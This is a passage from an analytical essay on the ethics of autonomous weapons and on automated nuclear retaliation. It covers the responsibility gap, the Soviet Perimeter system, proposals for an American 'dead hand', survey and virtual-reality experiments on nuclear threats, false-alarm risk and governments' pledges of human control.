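Soldiers' errors are more varied than machines' errors, but they are not independent either. A unit can share a false briefing or a brutal commander, as happened at My Lai. Engineers may be able to repair every machine with one update, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. An army could also limit the danger of many weapons sharing a fault by giving units different software, introducing updates gradually, and restricting how far each weapon may travel and how much ammunition it carries.

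Scharre prefers to keep a person involved wherever there is time. Human supervisors have a poor record, but they may be better at overseeing the system as a whole than at checking individual targets. It is much easier to notice that every drone is flying towards friendly troops than to notice that a file describes the wrong man.

### Cheaper wars

Autonomous weapons could make each war less deadly and still cause more deaths if they made wars more frequent. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to them and thinks it is almost certainly right as a description. Voters in democracies turn against wars in which many of their own soldiers die. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against the weapons, argues that governments will be more willing to go to war if none of their own soldiers will die.

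Heller strengthens the objection by citing experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries, in which support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose. Machines that spared more civilians would therefore remove another source of opposition to war. For example, if soldiers fought ten wars that each killed 10,000 civilians, 100,000 civilians would die. If machines cut the toll to 6,000 per war but governments fought 20 wars, 120,000 would die.

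Still, he does not think this justifies a ban. A ban would keep soldiers in danger to pressure politicians, and it would bind states defending themselves as well as aggressors. The objection also applies to high-altitude bombers, guided missiles and even sniper rifles, all of which protect the people who use them. He calls the result a tragedy, because making war more humane makes it harder to abolish.

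The point about soldiers is serious, because an invaded country would have good reason to resent a rule that made it send conscripts where it could have sent machines. The comparison with older weapons is less convincing. It may show that critics are inconsistent, but if guided missiles have also made war easier to start, that is no reason to dismiss the same effect in a new weapon. Heller says he supports whatever reduces civilian casualties and unnecessary suffering, so he should oppose autonomous weapons if the harm from additional wars outweighed the lives saved in each war. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to say whether it would. Machines might also prevent some wars by making small countries harder to invade.

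### Dignity

All the objections so far concern results, and good enough results could overcome them. Heyns separates whether machines can select targets properly from whether they should have the power of life and death. He takes a firmer view than he did in 2013, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life and dignity even if they targeted better than humans and could save many lives. He accepts some autonomy in weapons, provided people keep meaningful control over them.

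Put as premises, his argument about dignity is roughly this:

1. An attacker must treat even a lawful target as a human being and not as an object.
2. This requires a person to decide, at the time, whether to kill that particular target.
3. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody makes that decision.

It follows that using the weapon against people is wrong, however few mistakes it makes.

Heller's best reply is to premise 2. Armies have long killed people without making a decision about each one. A gunner who returns fire at an enemy battery does not know who is beside it, and a bomber's crew cannot see the people it kills. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. If premise 2 is true, much of modern warfare violates human dignity, and the objection is hardly specific to autonomous weapons.

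Schwarz and Renic answer that the soldier in these cases still understands what it means to kill a person, and that the older weapons work within much narrower limits. An officer who releases a swarm of drones can also have that understanding, so the limits are a better distinction. A torpedo crew knows it is attacking a submarine in a particular stretch of sea, whereas someone who sends a machine to hunt for fighters across a province for a month knows very little about whom it will kill. The dignity argument is therefore most plausible against weapons with broad instructions, and weak against a machine that clears one trench in an hour.

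Some writers appeal to the victim's experience instead. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen uses evidence from Yemen to argue that people care whether a machine or a soldier kills them. Heller points out that the Yemeni evidence concerns drones with human pilots, and that a person under a falling bomb could not know whether a human or a machine had chosen the target. He adds that some victims might prefer to be killed by a machine because it could not hate them.

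### Respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases his objection on the relationship between the killer and the person killed. In the passages that Heller quotes, Sparrow calls autonomous weapons evil in themselves because they violate the respect for an enemy's humanity that underlies the rules of war. His argument has three main premises:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if the killer respects the humanity of the person killed.
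2. A machine cannot respect anyone.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses the target, no human has the required relationship with that person.

Sparrow himself gives a strong reply to the third premise. He grants that the robot could be a tool, in which case the relationship would be between the target and the officer who released it. The officer would not know exactly whom the robot will kill, but that does not seem to Sparrow to rule out such a relationship. If a bomber's crew can respect enemies far below, he finds it unclear why the officer could not respect the robot's targets.

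Sparrow also concedes that if the weapons killed fewer noncombatants than human troops do, the case for them would be strong, whatever the other ethical concerns. This suggests that he would weigh respect against lives, though it does not refute his claim about respect. Other opponents would not weigh the two, and Amoroso and his co-authors, for example, hold that no improvement in the machines' performance could override dignity.

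Heller argues that people who would forbid autonomous weapons even if they saved lives must accept more civilian deaths and more unnecessary suffering among combatants, and regards this as the most serious fault in their position. The charge is accurate, since such a ban would let some people die who could have been saved.

That alone does not make the objection wrong. Armies may not kill prisoners, even if guarding them ties up troops who could be protecting a village, and few people think this rule depends on which choice saves more lives. Schwarz and Renic complain that Heller faults these arguments partly for being deontological, which assumes what he needs to prove.

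But a ban on autonomous weapons would mostly harm people other than those whose dignity it protects. It would ensure that a human being decided to kill the enemy fighter, while bystanders whom the machine would have spared would die. Those bystanders would not receive much respect from their killers either, because a soldier who shoots a farmer he mistakes for a gunman has not considered whether to kill a farmer.

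The objection that a machine does not act for moral reasons gets weaker the more lives the machine would save. Three philosophers whom Heller cites, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, think that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh it. A ban would be much easier to defend if the machines saved only ten people in a long war.

### The responsibility gap

If a soldier murders a family, a court can punish the soldier, but it cannot punish a machine. Critics fear that autonomous weapons will leave nobody to blame for some wrongful deaths, a problem known as the responsibility or accountability gap. Sparrow has argued that using such weapons is unethical unless somebody can be responsible for what they do. The argument runs:

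1. Armies may use lethal force only if somebody is answerable for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. Nobody is answerable for a death that nobody intended or could foresee.
3. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill in ways that nobody intended or could foresee.

On this view, armies may not use them.

Heller accepts that such deaths will happen, but replies that premise 1 would also forbid armies to use soldiers. A soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent, and neither has a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters. Heller therefore thinks the proper test is whether machines would cause more of these unpunishable deaths than soldiers do.

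He also thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of finding a guilty person among the many people who build and use a weapon. Suppose a machine mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. If the programmer who tested it knew about the fault, a court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime, even if the officer who switched the machine on knew nothing about it. The machine's records would help investigators. After one such failure, an officer who kept using the weapon could hardly claim not to know about the fault.

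Bo agrees that the human gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She blames laws that mostly punish intended harm, a lack of political will, and a habit of calling every failure a mistake. After the Kabul strike of 2021, for instance, the Pentagon punished nobody. Bo expects future prosecutions to focus more on failures to supervise a weapon and on risks that its users could have foreseen. She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. In some aviation accidents, investigators still held pilots responsible even though automatic systems had taken over much of the flying.

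Heller and his critics are partly measuring different things. Suppose soldiers make ten wrongful attacks and a court punishes one of them, while machines make five and nobody can be punished. Unpunished attacks fall from nine to five, so by Heller's count the accountability gap has shrunk. Someone who thinks every victim's family is owed accountability may care more that the chance of getting it has fallen from 10% to zero. For a bereaved family, though, fewer attacks are surely the greater benefit.

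Soldiers can also be held responsible when they have committed no war crime. An army can discipline a careless soldier, take away his weapon or prosecute him for negligence under its own military code. Heller's comparison leaves most of this out. States could create something similar for machines by naming an officer who answers for each weapon's performance, and by promising to compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault.

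Such measures would close much of the gap for ordinary errors but would help less with a fault shared by a thousand identical weapons. Heller argues that nobody can plead ignorance after the first failure, but this holds only if the first failure is small enough to learn from.

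## Automated nuclear retaliation

A few strategists want machines that could order a nuclear launch, even though a mistaken launch might leave nobody able to learn from it. They fear that a leader who had suffered a nuclear attack might decide not to strike back, out of clear thinking or pity rather than error. An enemy who expected this would be more willing to attack.

### Why an enemy might doubt the threat

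A simple game with invented payoffs shows the problem. One state decides whether to launch a nuclear attack on another. If it attacks, the defender decides whether to retaliate.

| What happens | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack and retaliation | −100 | −110 |

The defender chooses whether to retaliate after its cities have been destroyed. Retaliation cannot restore them, and the defender would lose another 10 through fallout and further strikes, so it prefers not to retaliate. The attacker can predict this, so it attacks and gains 10, whatever the defender has threatened. This is the *credibility problem*, in which an enemy may not believe a threat that a leader would have no reason to carry out.

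A machine that always retaliates takes the choice away from the defender. An attacker that knows about the machine expects to lose 100 by attacking, so it holds back and the defender keeps its cities.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how bargainers can strengthen their position by giving up a choice. He also saw that a threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe it, because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, where he might slip, the other may give in.

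In the same year, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought the threat would be frightening and credible, but he rejected the machine because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

Schelling's point about uncertain threats weakens the case for automating retaliation. If the attacker in the game thinks the defender will retaliate with probability *p*, its expected payoff from attacking is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*. This is positive only when *p* is below about 9%, so the attacker has to be at least 91% sure that the defender will do nothing. A leader could retaliate out of anger or duty, or to destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired. An enemy would need great confidence to rule all of that out, although a desperate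 enemy, or one with more to gain, might accept a higher risk.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system partly of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. The published version of Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026) describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, the system used sensors to look for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause. If it detected an explosion, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

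Accounts differ about that officer. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, an article by the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for the defence website War on the Rocks, does not mention him. It says that the loss of contact triggers special missiles that transmit launch codes to the remaining nuclear forces. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* also describes a system that would fire all the remaining missiles once it detected an attack. It adds that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Outsiders cannot check either statement or find out how often anyone switches the system on.

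The officer's role matters because he would face the same choice as the defender in the game. His country would be in ruins, and he would gain nothing by launching. If he existed, Perimeter solved the problem of an enemy who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders and cutting their communications, but not the problem of a survivor who decides against revenge.

Secrecy also made Perimeter a poor doomsday machine, since it could deter only those who knew about it. Bruce Blair made it widely known in the West in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its main purpose may have been to reassure Soviet leaders. Lowther and McGiffin note that it let them wait out a first strike and still retaliate. A leader who trusted Perimeter would have had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, so partial automation could have made a mistaken war less likely.

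### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an American system that would do more than Perimeter. They worry more about time than about a leader's reluctance. Missiles launched from submarines can already reach the United States in about 15 minutes, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive in six. They doubt that a president could detect such an attack, decide and send orders before the missiles hit.

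Under their plan, the president would choose responses in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted and direct forces to carry it out. They conceded that AI was "no panacea" and listed the plan as one of four options. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent, and putting American missiles close enough to rivals to frighten them into arms control.

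Their later article adds a manual mode, in which the system would only remind the president of the response chosen in peacetime. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy about the switch. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they did not.

A critic replied in War on the Rocks that the 2019 plan misjudged the threats, expected too much of automation and was "a recipe for disaster". The argument about time is also weaker than it looks, because launching within six minutes would not stop the missiles already in flight, and submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate hours or days later. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans, but most of those people would die however quickly the United States fired back.

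Their better objection is that an attack could kill the president and cut communications, leaving the submarines without orders. That is a reason to give more surviving people the authority to order a launch, or to build something like the version of Perimeter with an officer in a bunker, but it does not require a machine that fires before anything has exploded.

The manual mode is the most attractive part of the plan. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president who had to respond to an attack would be learning how to do it at the time. Thinking through the options in peacetime would probably lead to better decisions than starting with six minutes left. The automatic mode adds a serious weakness. The system would match an attack to the closest scenario the president had considered, but a single missile of unknown origin might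 resemble none of them.

### Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment

Perimeter was meant for defence. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could also use automation to get away with aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war over a conquered neighbour is ordinarily hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the state's own destruction. The threat may be easier to believe if a computer will carry it out.

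They tested this with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, the order to launch would come from people. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public read one of these versions, and each member of parliament (MP) read both in random order. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the ordinary one:

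| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | lower | no clear difference | about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

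In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. That survey stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The two later surveys left this out to make the test harder.

MPs were less willing to defy the machine than Putin, even though they thought it hardly any more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either could be true, but both differ from their theory, in which the target backs down because it thinks a launch is more likely. The 9-point difference in MPs' willingness also amounts to only about ten people.

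The public's fear of accidents is also a problem for anyone who hopes to use such a machine for coercion, because a coercive threat has to make defiance more dangerous than obedience. In the first survey, automation raised the estimated chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO defied Putin and by about 13 if it obeyed, so automation did not increase the safety gained by obeying. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident may still make a target back down. This makes most sense if the target expects Russia to switch the machine off afterwards.

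Readers of the story also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that automation can make some people more cautious in an imagined crisis, but weak evidence that it would determine the outcome of a real one. It also tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, so it provides little evidence about whether a country that had already suffered a nuclear attack would retaliate.

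### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt studied retaliation more directly with *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation. The participant plays an American president who is warned of an apparent missile attack and has about 15 minutes to respond. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where both were visiting researchers, says they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations.

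An aide offers the president three ways to retaliate, with estimated deaths ranging from 5 million to 45 million. Most participants chose one. Kütt, quoted in International Society for Presence Research's *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, said while the study was still under way that "only very few decided not to respond", but gave no percentages. Weiner and Kütt (2025) later deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming attack.

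The defender in the game never retaliates, but most of these participants did. If real leaders behave similarly, an enemy already has good reason to believe the threat, and a machine would add little credibility. This weakens the case for an automated system, but it doesn't support relying on human judgement either. The participants were responding to a warning, so many of them would presumably have launched on a convincing false alarm as well. Petrov's restraint offers little reassurance, because he had to judge whether an alarm was real, whereas the participants chose from a list of counterattacks.

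The list of options itself may have encouraged people to retaliate. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that most people retaliate when the list omits the option not to launch, but many choose that option when it is included. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes surveys in which the presentation of the options also strongly influenced people's choices. Planners therefore cannot count on a fixed level of human restraint. Adding a "do not launch" option to the president's briefing might increase restraint with almost no effort.

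As in other simulated crises, the participants knew that nobody would die. The campaign group Global Zero, which helped pay for the project, also has a policy to promote. *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* calls for an end to launching on warning and for more time to decide. The simulation's results support that proposal better than they support automated retaliation, since 15 minutes is short mainly because the president is trying to fire land-based missiles before they are destroyed.

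### The cost of one false alarm

A machine that makes retaliation more credible is worth having only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and that the machine would halve it. It would then prevent one war every 2,000 years on average. If it launched by mistake more often than that, it would make nuclear war more likely.

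Keeping mistaken launches to less than one every 2,000 years is a very demanding standard. If a serious false alarm occurred once every ten years, the machine could launch in response to fewer than 1 in 200 of them. To show with 95% confidence that it met the standard, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. They could save time by simulating false alarms, but they could simulate only the kinds they had thought of.

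A machine's output can also reflect its owners' fears. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it mostly information that fitted their existing belief in American aggression, and the program's biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983.

The risk depends greatly on what triggers the system. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have triggered Perimeter as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, because nothing had exploded on Soviet soil. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would respond to incoming missiles before they landed, so it would depend on the same kind of warning that failed in those years. Their requirement that different algorithms agree would not help if all of them received the same false data. They also want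 satellites and radars to confirm each other, a better safeguard that would have exposed the false alarm of November 1979. But the president would switch to automatic mode in a crisis, when false alarms may be more common.

On a battlefield, an army can reasonably prefer a machine with a lower average error rate. The army makes many decisions, so it can count the mistakes, withdraw a bad weapon and save lives over time. This reasoning fails for nuclear launch, where the first mistake could start a war that leaves no chance to correct it. Probabilities still matter for a single decision, but an average error rate lumps a mistaken launch together with errors that could not start a war.

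Suppose that one in 1,000 alarms is caused by a real attack. People would fail to retaliate in half of real attacks and launch on 1 in 100,000 false alarms. A machine would fail to retaliate in 1% of real attacks and launch on 1 in 10,000 false alarms. Over the 1,000 alarms, people would make about 0.51 errors on average and the machine about 0.11. The machine is nearly five times better by the battlefield standard, but it is ten times as likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

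The two kinds of error also have different consequences than at a checkpoint. A guard who misses an attacker lets him kill people, but a leader who fails to retaliate after a nuclear attack may save millions of people in the other country. In the game, he also spares his own country further harm. Reliable retaliation is useful only because of what the enemy believes beforehand. A state might therefore do best with a machine that its enemies believe is active but that is secretly switched off, though this advantage would last only until a spy discovered the deception.

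### Promises of human control

Governments with nuclear weapons have mostly promised to keep people in charge of them. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in a document submitted during a 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That document also covered the actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision.

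The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the later commitments. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration said in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases. China, India and Pakistan have stated support for human control.

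Russia's position is less clear. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no such pledge. Later that year, Russia told the treaty's review conference that human involvement and judgement played a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It did not promise to continue this practice, and its leaders could decide to activate Perimeter without contradicting the statement.

The United Nations has done less on launch decisions. General Assembly resolution 79/239 covers military AI in general and does not bind states. Pakistan responded by urging all nuclear powers to endorse human control. Russia accepted human control as an important limit but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

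Whether the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would meet a commitment to human control depends on how the commitment is worded. A president who chose the responses in advance could claim to have made the decision and so kept the 2024 promise. The American law seems stricter, because it calls for a positive action to carry out the launch, and nobody would take one when the missiles appeared. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, warns that governments have no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". Even a person who must press the button may rely entirely on an AI system's warning, and automation bias could then make the promise nearly worthless. A speaker on a podcast by Lawfare, an American legal website, also said that the US–China statement leaves much of the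 real concern unaddressed.

As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were holding no active talks on implementing or enforcing the principle, according to the Arms Control Association. In November, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for security agreements that would turn the principle into operational safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, which would cover the information a leader receives as well as the final order. A group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, asked for longer decision times and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, citing the fallibility of both AI and humans. Requiring a second person's agreement could make retaliation less certain, which gives anyone who takes the credibility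 problem seriously a reason to object.

Verification would be difficult. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, and a government could switch a system from manual to automatic minutes after an inspection. Inspectors could more easily check a physical step, such as a key that an officer has to turn before a missile can receive its launch code. They would still need a way to confirm that engineers had not built a bypass.
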